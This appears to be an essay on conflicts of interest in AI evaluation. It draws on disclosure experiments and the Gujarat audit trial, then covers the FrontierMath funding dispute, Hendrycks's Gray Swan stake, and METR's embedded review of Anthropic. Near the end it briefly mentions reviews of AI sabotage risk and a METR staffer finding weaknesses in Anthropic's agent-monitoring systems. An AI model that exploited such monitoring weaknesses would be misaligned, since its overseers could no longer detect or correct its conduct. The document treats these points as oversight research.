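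When advisers did not disclose their conflict of interest, 42% of choosers picked the worse lottery. When advisers disclosed it, 76% did. Disclosure lowered choosers' trust in the advice, but it also in effect turned the advice into a request for a favour, leaving choosers more uncomfortable about rejecting it and more inclined to help the adviser. The gap grew when the prizes were worth about two and a half times as much, with 30% picking the worse lottery without disclosure and 75% with it.

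The advisers' own choices fit the licensing explanation. Advisers whose chooser had picked B could then privately choose either lottery for themselves. Among those who had disclosed their conflict, 62% took the better lottery, which they had steered the chooser away from, compared with 33% of those who had not disclosed. In the second experiment the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance.

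People who hear an adviser disclose a conflict may worry more about insulting the adviser than about helping them. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, played 112 people a recording of a doctor recommending a clinical trial. Some heard the doctor add that the drug's manufacturer would pay a referral fee. On a five-point scale, disclosure lowered trust from 4.02 to 3.68. Worry that refusing would tell the doctor they thought he was biased rose from 2.41 to 3.13. People were about as likely to follow the advice with the disclosure as without it, perhaps because the two effects cancelled out. The worry persisted when the law required the disclosure and when the conflict was small. It also appeared with a non-financial conflict, so an evaluator who discloses a position in a campaign group may be as awkward to contradict as one who discloses a consulting contract.

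This pressure is a particular risk in AI evaluation, where the few people qualified to challenge an evaluator often know them personally, but it is easy to reduce. When a third party disclosed the conflict in the dice experiment, 53% of choosers picked the worse lottery, compared with 75% when the adviser disclosed it in person. The pressure also fell when people could decide in private or change their minds later. The FDA already has an official read out members' conflicts, and the heart associations have their panellists vote confidentially.

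### When disclosure makes advisers more careful

In all these experiments, advisers could not avoid their conflicts of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2013), in *Nothing to Declare*, compared this with a situation in which advisers could. Advisers knew how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled. The people they advised saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if their estimate was within ten of the right number.

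In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, every adviser earned more if the partner guessed too high. Disclosure again backfired, raising the average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. In the second, with 101 pairs, advisers could choose between pay for a high estimate and pay for an accurate one. Without disclosure, 63% chose pay for a high estimate. When they knew their partner would learn of their choice, only 33% did. Average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to eight, and the share of partners who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

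The improvement seems to have come from advisers who turned the conflict down. Those who accepted it gave inflated advice with or without disclosure, with no significant difference between the two conditions. In a third experiment, with university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict without disclosure, 16% when they had to disclose it and 23% when they could choose whether to. Optional disclosure worked nearly as well as compulsory disclosure, but the partners always learned if an adviser had chosen not to disclose. Readers of an evaluation report with no conflict statement, by contrast, may not notice that anything is missing.

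An evaluator can't undo a former job at a developer, but can decline a new consulting contract or a seat on a campaign group's board. A disclosure rule is therefore more likely to deter new ties than to neutralise old ones. It can deter new ties only if evaluators know about the rule before they accept them.

Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias among advisers who believed that clients come first and increased it among those who believed that self-interest does, because it reminded them of the norm they thought applied. Evaluators who see accuracy as their duty to the public might respond like the first group.

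### Reviewers who saw authors' conflicts

The advisers and listeners in these studies were mostly amateurs. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) tested disclosure on experts doing their normal work. The randomised trial ran at the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* from 2014 to 2018 and covered 1,480 manuscripts, 838 reviewers and 3,041 completed reviews. A computer randomly chose whether the first reviewer of each manuscript would see the authors' declared conflicts, then alternated for later reviewers, so the researchers could compare reviews of the same paper with and without disclosure. Reviewers did not know the authors' names.

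Receiving the declarations made no detectable difference to reviewers' ratings. Reviewers who received them rated the manuscripts 2.74 out of 5 on average, and those who did not rated them 2.70. For papers with a declared conflict, the average ratings were 2.96 and 2.85, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of -0.05 to 0.26. The journal's editors had said that a difference of about 0.4 would change their decision on a paper, so the trial was large enough to detect an effect that mattered. Most reviewers remembered seeing the declarations. They also said that conflicts were important and that they could correct for them.

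This result has limits. The declared conflicts included government and university grants, which few reviewers would hold against a paper. Among the 115 manuscripts with commercial funding, the ratings were 2.88 with disclosure and 2.85 without, so a fall of more than a quarter of a point is unlikely. However, the trial was not designed to compare types of funding. The ratings may also not reflect a change in trust. Løberg, a commentator quoted in the Norwegian medical journal Tidsskriftet (2020), suggests that knowing about a conflict may affect a paper's credibility more than its perceived quality. Reviewers who had checked the methods and found them sound may also have been right to ignore the funding. John and colleagues point out that nobody tells reviewers what to do with a disclosure.

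People asked directly about conflicts react much more strongly. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) surveyed economists and the American public for *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*. According to Chicago Booth Review, about 1,500 members of the public rated how much they believed the findings of nine hypothetical papers before and after learning of a conflict, and their trust fell by about a third. Barrios and colleagues estimate that readers value a conflicted paper 39% less than an identical one without a conflict.

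The estimated discount can be larger than the fall in trust when a conflict is disclosed, because readers already suspect hidden conflicts. Suppose a reader gives a paper without conflicts a trust score of 100 and a conflicted one 61, and thinks that 40% of all papers are conflicted. They will give a paper they know nothing about a score of 84. Learning of a conflict lowers the score from 84 to 61, a fall of 27%, compared with the discount of 39%. If the paper has no conflicts, the same suspicion lowers its score by 16 points. Such suspicion is widespread. ProMarket reports that only 2% of the economists surveyed thought their academic peers disclosed their conflicts adequately.

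The survey does not show that people discount this much in practice, because it drew attention to the conflict just before asking about trust, and respondents could guess the sensible answer. John and colleagues make this criticism of earlier surveys of doctors, and note that one study that hid its purpose by showing each doctor a single abstract found no effect. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment in which patients learned from disclosures sent by post, but the researchers warn against relying on patients to use such information to correct for a doctor's bias.

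### Readers who can check the work

Unlike the students in the jar experiment, regulators see many AI evaluation reports and can ask specialists for help. Cain expects disclosure to work better for experienced people who know how much to discount the advice, such as institutional investors and managers in government agencies.

Disclosure also works better when lies come to light. Cain describes an experiment by Koch and Schmidt in which disclosure at first had the same perverse effect, but advice became less biased as the participants gained experience. The advisers knew the right answer, and everyone else learned it at the end of each round. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that such results apply to medicine, because the experiments make it unrealistically clear when an adviser is lying. Outside the laboratory, a biased expert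 can usually call a bad judgement an honest mistake, and may sincerely believe that it was one.

AI evaluations fall on both sides of this divide. If an evaluator publishes the code and data behind a test score, a rival can rerun the test and expose a false result. Rivals can't do this with a judgement based on a developer's confidential records, and it may take years to find out whether the judgement was right. Disclosure should therefore work better for the score than for the judgement, although a conflict has more room to influence the judgement. Like many expert readers of evaluation reports, the journal reviewers knew the subject and could read the methods but had not seen the work done.

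Disclosure can make an evaluator more persuasive. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and trust the blogger more. The effect weakened when readers stopped to think about the disclosure, as a regulator's staff presumably would. In AI, inferring expertise from a disclosure is often partly correct, because someone who has worked for a developer probably knows more about its models. Many people will also hear only a headline about the evaluator's verdict, without the disclosure.

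### Telling the public and telling an official

Public disclosure leaves each reader to estimate the bias and correct for it, which people seem to do badly or not at all. An official who learns of a tie before the evaluation starts can act without knowing how large the bias is, by appointing someone else, adding a second reviewer, or keeping the evaluator away from the question that the tie concerns. John and colleagues similarly suggest that journal editors could bring in a methodologist or an extra reviewer when authors have serious conflicts. Sah (2023) argues more generally in *The paradox of disclosure* that policies should move from revealing conflicts to resolving them. There is less evidence on how well the alternatives work, and Graham and colleagues (2025, *Research Integrity and Peer Review*) call for more research.

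An official can also do nothing, or go easy on a colleague, and outsiders can't object to a tie they never hear about. Publishing ties also lets researchers compare verdicts, as they did with the FDA's votes. This makes publication useful even if no reader discounts a verdict by the right amount. Some AI evaluators now publish their ties. But if the organiser first learns of a tie from the published report, it is too late to choose a different evaluator.

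## Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

A regulator can change who chooses the evaluator, who pays and who checks the work, instead of relying on disclosure. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment that made all three changes for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers compared the auditors' readings with independent measurements at the same plants to see how often auditors misreported, a check that is not possible for a vote on a drug.

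### The original system

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court introduced yearly audits for highly polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the wastewater and the boiler chimney's emissions, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off firms that filed false reports. But a plant could still switch to a more lenient firm. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. The board thought the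 reports too unreliable to act on and gave them only a cursory review. Industry sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits because the board did not follow up on them.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly moved about half of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010, which differed from the old one in four ways:

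- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges audited a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the firms they checked.
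- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of the plants that were still under the old system. Those plants' auditors did not expect this, and the board never saw the results.

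### Readings just below the limit

The misreporting is clearest for particles from boiler chimneys, which are legally limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, but the colleges found that 59% of plants were above it. The table gives the share of readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it).

| Plants | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
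|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the colleges' readings did not. This suggests false reporting, because if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, both sets of readings would have clustered there. The colleges also recorded more very low readings than the auditors did, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring anything.

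Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports than in the colleges' checks. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as the table shows.

The experiment also helps to separate the new system's effect on auditors from the selection of firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system, so the change did not come from better firms joining it. Duflo and colleagues also compared these firms' readings with the colleges' and found a less precise result in the same direction. Few studies of conflicts of interest come this close to isolating the effect of incentives on judgement.

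### Cleaner water at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.40. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, puts the fall at 28%. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, but these plants had long records of violations and the readings were probably genuine.

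Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because of how the board applied penalties. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was below one and a half times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. Accurate AI evaluations would likewise do little to change a developer's behaviour if nobody acted on a bad result.

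### Which change did the work

Three other things changed along with the payment, and every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much central payment, or any other part, contributed. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), an early proposal for AI audits, overlooks this when it cites the trial as evidence that audits are more accurate if a common pool of government-distributed funding pays for them. The money in the pool also did not come from the government.

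There is limited evidence on the effects of the reform's separate parts. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar rise under the old system. The researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the rise. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system after a recent surprise check, which suggests that these checks improve accuracy on their own. Higher pay probably did not improve reporting simply by giving audit firms more resources, because firms that worked under both systems could have spent the extra money on audits under either.

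Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform closes a loophole left by the others. If the fee rises but nobody checks the readings, auditors can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If someone checks the readings but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in work. And if the fee does not cover the cost of sampling, even a randomly assigned auditor will skip it. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

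A reform in Italy comes closer to testing random assignment alone. In December 2012, Italy began choosing municipal budget auditors by random draw instead of letting local politicians choose them, but left the rules on pay unchanged. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that municipalities' net surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9% after the reform, because they collected more property tax. The effect was stronger where the last auditor before the reform could have been reappointed, which suggests that auditors had been lenient in the hope of another term.

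However, Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors’ Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses fell. They conclude that the new auditors stopped municipalities from making their accounts look better than they were, citing fewer statistical signs of invented figures in accounts from central and southern Italy after the reform. The two studies define a surplus differently and use different comparison groups, so both could be right. But they disagree about whether higher or lower surpluses are a success, and neither had independently re-measured accounts to compare with the auditors' versions, whereas in Gujarat the colleges' readings showed which reports were closer to the truth.

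### What India adopted

The Gujarat board approved a revised scheme in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a nonprofit that supported the study. The scheme provides for random allocation of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits which plant. Because industry pays for the audits again, the scheme depends on denying each plant any say over which auditor it pays and how much.

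India's national audit rules, in force since August 2025, also assign auditors at random and bar them from projects to which they have personal, financial or professional links. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* says that a government officer's findings override the auditor's if the two conflict, with reasons in writing. This protects against lenient auditors only if the officers are more reliable. Policy Circle's commentary *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system still needs pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators.

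### Repeating an AI evaluation

Repeat checks suit AI test scores because a second team can rerun the test or regrade a random sample of the first team's transcripts. The developer would have to preserve the exact version tested, because AI systems change faster than factories. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

A verdict on whether a model would try to undermine human control can't be checked in the same way. A second team can study the same records and may find a factual error or neglected evidence. But if the two teams still disagree, there is no measurement like the colleges' readings to show which is right.

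How much a second opinion adds depends on whether the two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) raises this problem for AI systems that audit other AI systems, since two systems built on the same underlying model are likely to share blind spots. Suppose the first reviewer misses a fault with probability *p*, the second misses it with the same probability, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. Then

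probability that both miss it = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are unrelated, 1% of faults will get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% will, so the second review helps much less. People who trained together or share a view of AI risk may also make correlated errors. Pairing a reviewer who is worried about AI with a sceptical one would therefore be better than using two who agree.

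The accuracy bonus can be applied to AI evaluation only where someone can check the work. An organiser could pay more for test scores that a second team reproduces. But a judgement about future behaviour could be compared only with the second team's opinion. A bonus for matching that opinion would reward evaluators for guessing what their colleagues will say, and would discourage unusual verdicts, even correct ones.

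### Drawing from a small pool

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified for the same routine work. Italy had more than 150,000 registered accountants who could serve as auditors. The AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members, by contrast, have different specialities, so a random draw from all of them might send biosecurity experts to judge whether a model deceives its users. Such a mismatch could weaken the evaluation. In the latest abstract of the Italian study, Vannutelli reports that the reform worked better when the auditors had more expertise, and suggests a possible trade-off between avoiding bias and having enough information.

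Still, a draw removes the reward for leniency even when the pool is small. If three organisations are competent to do the next review, each has a one-in-three chance of getting it, however harsh its last report was. A draw also prevents developers and campaigners from picking an evaluator whose opinion they already know, although the organisation drawn may have a strong opinion.

Random assignment cannot do much about personal ties when the pool is small. In Italy, the share of auditors who lived in the municipality they audited fell from 31% to under 1%, and the improvements came mainly from places whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. AI evaluators drawn at random, however, would often still know the developer's staff. Frequent rotation could also waste expertise, since an evaluator needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of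 more than a year in fields where auditors need time to learn about each client.

Random assignment also works only if the developer has to accept the result. The Gujarat audits were compulsory, and the board could close a plant that did not submit one. Even so, about 30% of plants in the experiment filed no report in a given year. Most AI evaluations still depend on the developer's consent, and a developer that can reject the evaluator it is assigned can again choose who evaluates it. A developer can also gain influence over an evaluation by helping to choose the questions. *Outsider Oversight* describes an audit of the hiring-software company Pymetrics in which the company helped frame the auditors' questions. Until the law requires access, a developer could commit in advance to accept whichever qualified evaluator is drawn and to let that evaluator set the questions.

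### Paying for AI audits

A fixed fee is the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. Someone other than the developer would set the fee before the work starts, high enough to pay for a thorough evaluation. The evaluator would receive it whatever the verdict. This would help most where an evaluator sells its services to developers, as Apollo Research does. It would do less for METR, which depends on developers for access rather than pay. It would not address conflicts that arise because an evaluator owns shares in a developer or has published predictions about AI.

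Several proposals for AI audits would pool the money, as the Gujarat experiment did. But whoever runs the pool may have an interest in the results. A donor with shares in a developer could favour lenient evaluators, and a campaign group could favour ones already worried about AI. If the same body chose the evaluators and decided whether to renew their funding, they would have a reason to please it instead of the developer. Assigning evaluators at random, through a draw the funder does not control, would remove much of that reason, so it makes sense to adopt central payment and random assignment together.

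## Late disclosure at FrontierMath and Gray Swan

In 2024 OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and then announced a record score on it. Many of the mathematicians who had written the questions did not know who was paying. The same year Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, campaigned for a California bill that would have required safety audits, while holding a stake in Gray Swan, a start-up that sold AI safety tools. In both disputes, one over a developer and the other over an advocacy group, the financial tie became widely known only after people had relied on the work.

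### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, built FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished math problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, funded a pilot, and OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

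The main events were these:

- In November 2024 Epoch announced the benchmark. It had asked OpenAI for permission to name it as the funder, but did not yet have it.
- On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a FrontierMath score of just over 25%. The next-best model had managed about 2%. Epoch, which now had permission, added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support".
- In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that contributors had not known. Epoch apologised, and within days it published the terms on ownership and access.
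- On 18 April Epoch released its own test of the o3 model that OpenAI had by then put on sale. BusinessGhana reports a score of around 10%.

### What contributors knew

Epoch gave two accounts of its contract. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu first replied to the post that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the funder or its access to the data. Epoch later stated that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both accounts can be true if Epoch was allowed to mention a sponsor without naming it. Besiroglu also wrote that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians, but not systematically, that an AI lab was funding the work. So contributors did not hear OpenAI's name because of OpenAI's terms, but Epoch was responsible for not telling all of them that a developer was paying.

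Contributors had the earliest claim to disclosure, because they could still have refused the work. This would be true even if the scores were unbiased. A mathematician who worries about rapid AI progress may be glad to help the public measure it but unwilling to help a developer speed it up. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. According to The Decoder's summary of the LessWrong post, they had signed non-disclosure agreements that covered only the problems, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work. Nobody has counted how many would have declined had they known. Besiroglu conceded: "Our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work."

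Readers needed to know about OpenAI's involvement by 20 December at the latest, when OpenAI used FrontierMath to promote o3. The new line in the paper was vague, since "support" could mean money, advice or free computing. Epoch did not say until January that OpenAI had most of the answers, which mattered more than the funding to anyone judging o3's score.

### Whether access inflated the scores

OpenAI ran the December test itself, without Epoch. Its access to the problems could have raised the score in two ways. OpenAI could have trained o3 on them, although Besiroglu said that a verbal agreement forbade this. It could also have tried many versions of the model on the problems and kept the one that did best, which improves a score without training on the answers. Several commenters on the post worried more about the second. They also asked Epoch to get the agreement in writing, though one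 contributor doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI kept to it. The critics offered no evidence that OpenAI had done either. Besiroglu noted that OpenAI employees had publicly called the benchmark "strongly held out".

The usual safeguard is a set of problems that the developer has never seen. Besiroglu's reply gave the impression that Epoch already had one. But at about the same time, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that Epoch was still developing it, and Epoch's later statement confirmed this. Glazer believed that OpenAI's score was genuine, but said that Epoch could not vouch for the score until Epoch had run its own test.

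The 10% that Epoch measured in April does not show that OpenAI cheated. OpenAI had described its December figure of 25% as the result of heavy computing, and its published results also included a lower score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, and that OpenAI tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. A model that had memorised the answers would presumably have scored far above 25%. Subtler help, such as choosing between versions, would be much harder to detect.

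Even the planned held-out set was weak, because Epoch would withhold the solutions to its 50 problems but OpenAI would own and see the questions. Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this was not a test on problems new to OpenAI. The objection is fair, because a company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to answer them. Epoch did better with Tier 4, a later set of 50 harder problems. It made two public and withheld both the questions and solutions for another 20 from OpenAI.

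Epoch AI has since compared how OpenAI's models do on the two kinds of problem. Its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the figures for GPT-5.2 Pro, and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives those for GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where Epoch holds them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
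| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems that OpenAI could not see, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant. But with only 53 held-out problems, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-point gap runs from roughly −5 to +25 points, so the comparison could miss a sizeable advantage. The comparison also depends on the two sets being equally hard, which the Tier 4 results give some reason to doubt.

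None of this evidence shows that OpenAI's access distorted a score. It also can't settle the original question about the December figure, because it comes from later models, and Epoch tested the released version of o3 rather than the one that produced that figure.

### FrontierMath in 2026

After the dispute, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to publish that information. By 2026 its benchmark pages carried a notice that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had exclusive access to part of it. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats the notice beside its chart. Epoch also named the funder, Schmidt Sciences, at the top of its announcement of *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a newer benchmark of unsolved questions.

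Epoch has also disclosed payment for individual tests. When xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4, Epoch reported the payment, said it had signed no non-disclosure agreement and published a score of 2% on Tier 4. Technical errors on eight of the 48 problems probably lowered that score a little, but a paying customer would still have wanted a higher one.

Epoch AI's ties to AI developers have multiplied. Its funding page lists two more projects with OpenAI in 2026, an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for the unsolved problems. It also lists work with Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch says that most of its money comes from grants and donations, and Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million in October 2026. But the page gives amounts for nearly all the donations and for none of the work with companies, so readers cannot tell how much Epoch depends on any one developer.

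Errors in the problems were a bigger defect than anything critics had shown about OpenAI's access. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch released a new version in June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Nobody has linked the errors to the funding, but the contract made them harder for outsiders to find because Epoch could not share the problems without OpenAI's consent. Any secret benchmark has this drawback to some degree.

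The corrected version of FrontierMath has not obviously favoured its owner, OpenAI. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's model scored 88% on Tier 4 and OpenAI's about 75%. Access to the benchmark therefore does not guarantee first place, but GPT-5.5 might have scored even lower without that access.

### The charge against Hendrycks

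SB 1047 was a 2024 bill to impose safety requirements on developers of large AI models, including audits by outside firms. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it with three co-sponsoring groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs. Hendrycks defended the bill online and testified for it before a state committee on 2 July. Two weeks later Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded, announced itself publicly after working in secret.

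Brandon Gorrell set out the case against Hendrycks that week in Pirate Wires (2024), a technology publication. CAIS's political arm had helped write a bill that would require developers to buy audits, and Gray Swan sold tools that could supply the evidence for those audits. Hendrycks could therefore profit from a market his campaign had helped create, and his company might set the standards regulators used to judge AI models.

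Hendrycks replied that the audits would resemble those of an accounting firm such as PwC, checking whether a developer had done what it said it had, but not whether its testing was good enough. He wrote that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them and that, as an adviser, he was not involved in any such work. Gorrell answered that such an auditor would still need test results, and that Gray Swan's tool Shade could produce them. Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as a co-founder and chief strategy adviser, a larger role than "advisor" suggests.

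Gorrell was right that a company can gain from an audit law without auditing anyone, which is enough for a conflict of interest. Other parts of the charge are weaker. Gorrell wrote that CAIS's political arm had written the bill "in all but name", but the group's senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, had said in May that the group gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. The article's claim that the bill would let a new state agency designate the auditors also had to be corrected.

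### What divestment removed

On 25 July, six days after the article, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an adviser without pay or equity. The company added that it took no position on SB 1047 and would never become a compliance auditor. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, values the equity he gave up at about $20 million and takes his decision as a sign that he is incorruptible.

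If that figure is right, a law that raised Gray Swan's value by 10% would have made Hendrycks $2 million richer before he divested and no richer afterwards. Disclosure alone would have left that incentive in place. Recusal would have removed it, but would also have taken one of the bill's best-informed supporters out of the debate. Divestment let him keep campaigning, and he bore the cost himself. Public scrutiny seems to have prompted him to divest, much as the prospect of disclosure led advisers to turn down conflicts of interest in Sah and Loewenstein's dot experiment.

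After divesting, Hendrycks still advised Gray Swan, and a founder may want his company to do well even if he owns none of it. He kept his advocacy tie as the leader of CAIS, and he had a reputation to protect as someone who had warned publicly about AI. Gray Swan's other owners could still gain from stricter rules. Divestment also could not change the testimony he had given while he held the stake.

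It is better to avoid such a stake from the start. Hendrycks has advised xAI, the developer founded by Elon Musk, since 2023, and he told Time that he takes a salary of $1 a year and no equity to avoid conflicts of interest. This addresses the financial conflict, but he still has a professional tie to a developer, and readers should know about it when CAIS comments on xAI or its competitors.

### Who should have known about the stake

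Wiener's office had the strongest claim to know about Hendrycks's stake, starting when he both held it and was helping with the bill. Next came the legislators who heard him on 2 July, and then the members of the public whom CAIS's political arm was asking to lobby for the bill. They could all see that he spoke for a campaign and discount his arguments accordingly, but they had less reason to suspect a commercial interest in AI safety testing. Gray Swan did not say in its statement whether he had told Wiener privately. A start-up may have good reasons to keep its plans quiet before launch, but Hendrycks could have told the senator's staff in confidence, or waited to take the equity until the legislature had finished with the bill.

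Nobody has shown that Hendrycks's stake changed the bill or his testimony. He was already running an organisation devoted to AI risk, and he may have co-founded Gray Swan for the same reason that he backed the bill, in which case the stake would not explain his support. Two other groups, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action, co-sponsored the bill, and Gorrell did not accuse either of having a stake in Gray Swan. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so it never created the market that Gorrell described.

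The same standard applies to the bill's opponents, who include the investor Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2024). An investor with shares in companies that a bill would regulate has a financial interest in defeating it, so legislators have as much reason to ask about those shares as about Hendrycks's.

Divestment would have done little at FrontierMath, where OpenAI's influence came from owning the problems and seeing the answers. The held-out problems were a better remedy there. Epoch does invest part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, which it could sell. It argues that gains on these stocks would give it more money just when its work matters most. The portfolio is diversified, so it gives Epoch little reason to favour one developer over another, but Epoch still benefits when the industry whose progress it measures does well.

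## METR's assessments of Anthropic in 2026

Unlike Epoch AI, which tests models from outside the companies that build them, METR now does part of its work inside Anthropic. In about a year, it went from commenting on Anthropic's written safety arguments to placing staff in the company's offices. METR has published many of its own constraints and its critics have described others, making this the best-documented case in AI of an evaluator with close ties to a developer.

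### From reviewing reports to working inside

Anthropic argues in its risk reports that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. In October 2025 METR (2025) reviewed the first of these reports, a pilot on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, after seeing drafts with and without Anthropic's redactions. In March METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and promised a further review if the public version changed in ways that affected METR's opinion. The same month METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

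In a September 2026 essay that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading developer to give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of lasting access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to giving this access without waiting for its competitors.

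On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR's assessment had begun. The company gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Akinai (2026), writing for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, adds that the six employees could use almost the same systems as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic could still require redactions.

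In the announcement, Anthropic also says what it looks for in an evaluator, including expertise, such as an understanding of how tests can mislead, and independence, which it defines as owning no equity in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from developers, which supports its financial independence. Operational independence is harder to claim for a team that works in Anthropic's offices, uses its computers, and sees the evidence only for as long as Anthropic allows. Every embedded evaluator has this problem. The requirement makes more sense if it means that the evaluator could survive without Anthropic. METR probably could, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

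### The November assessment

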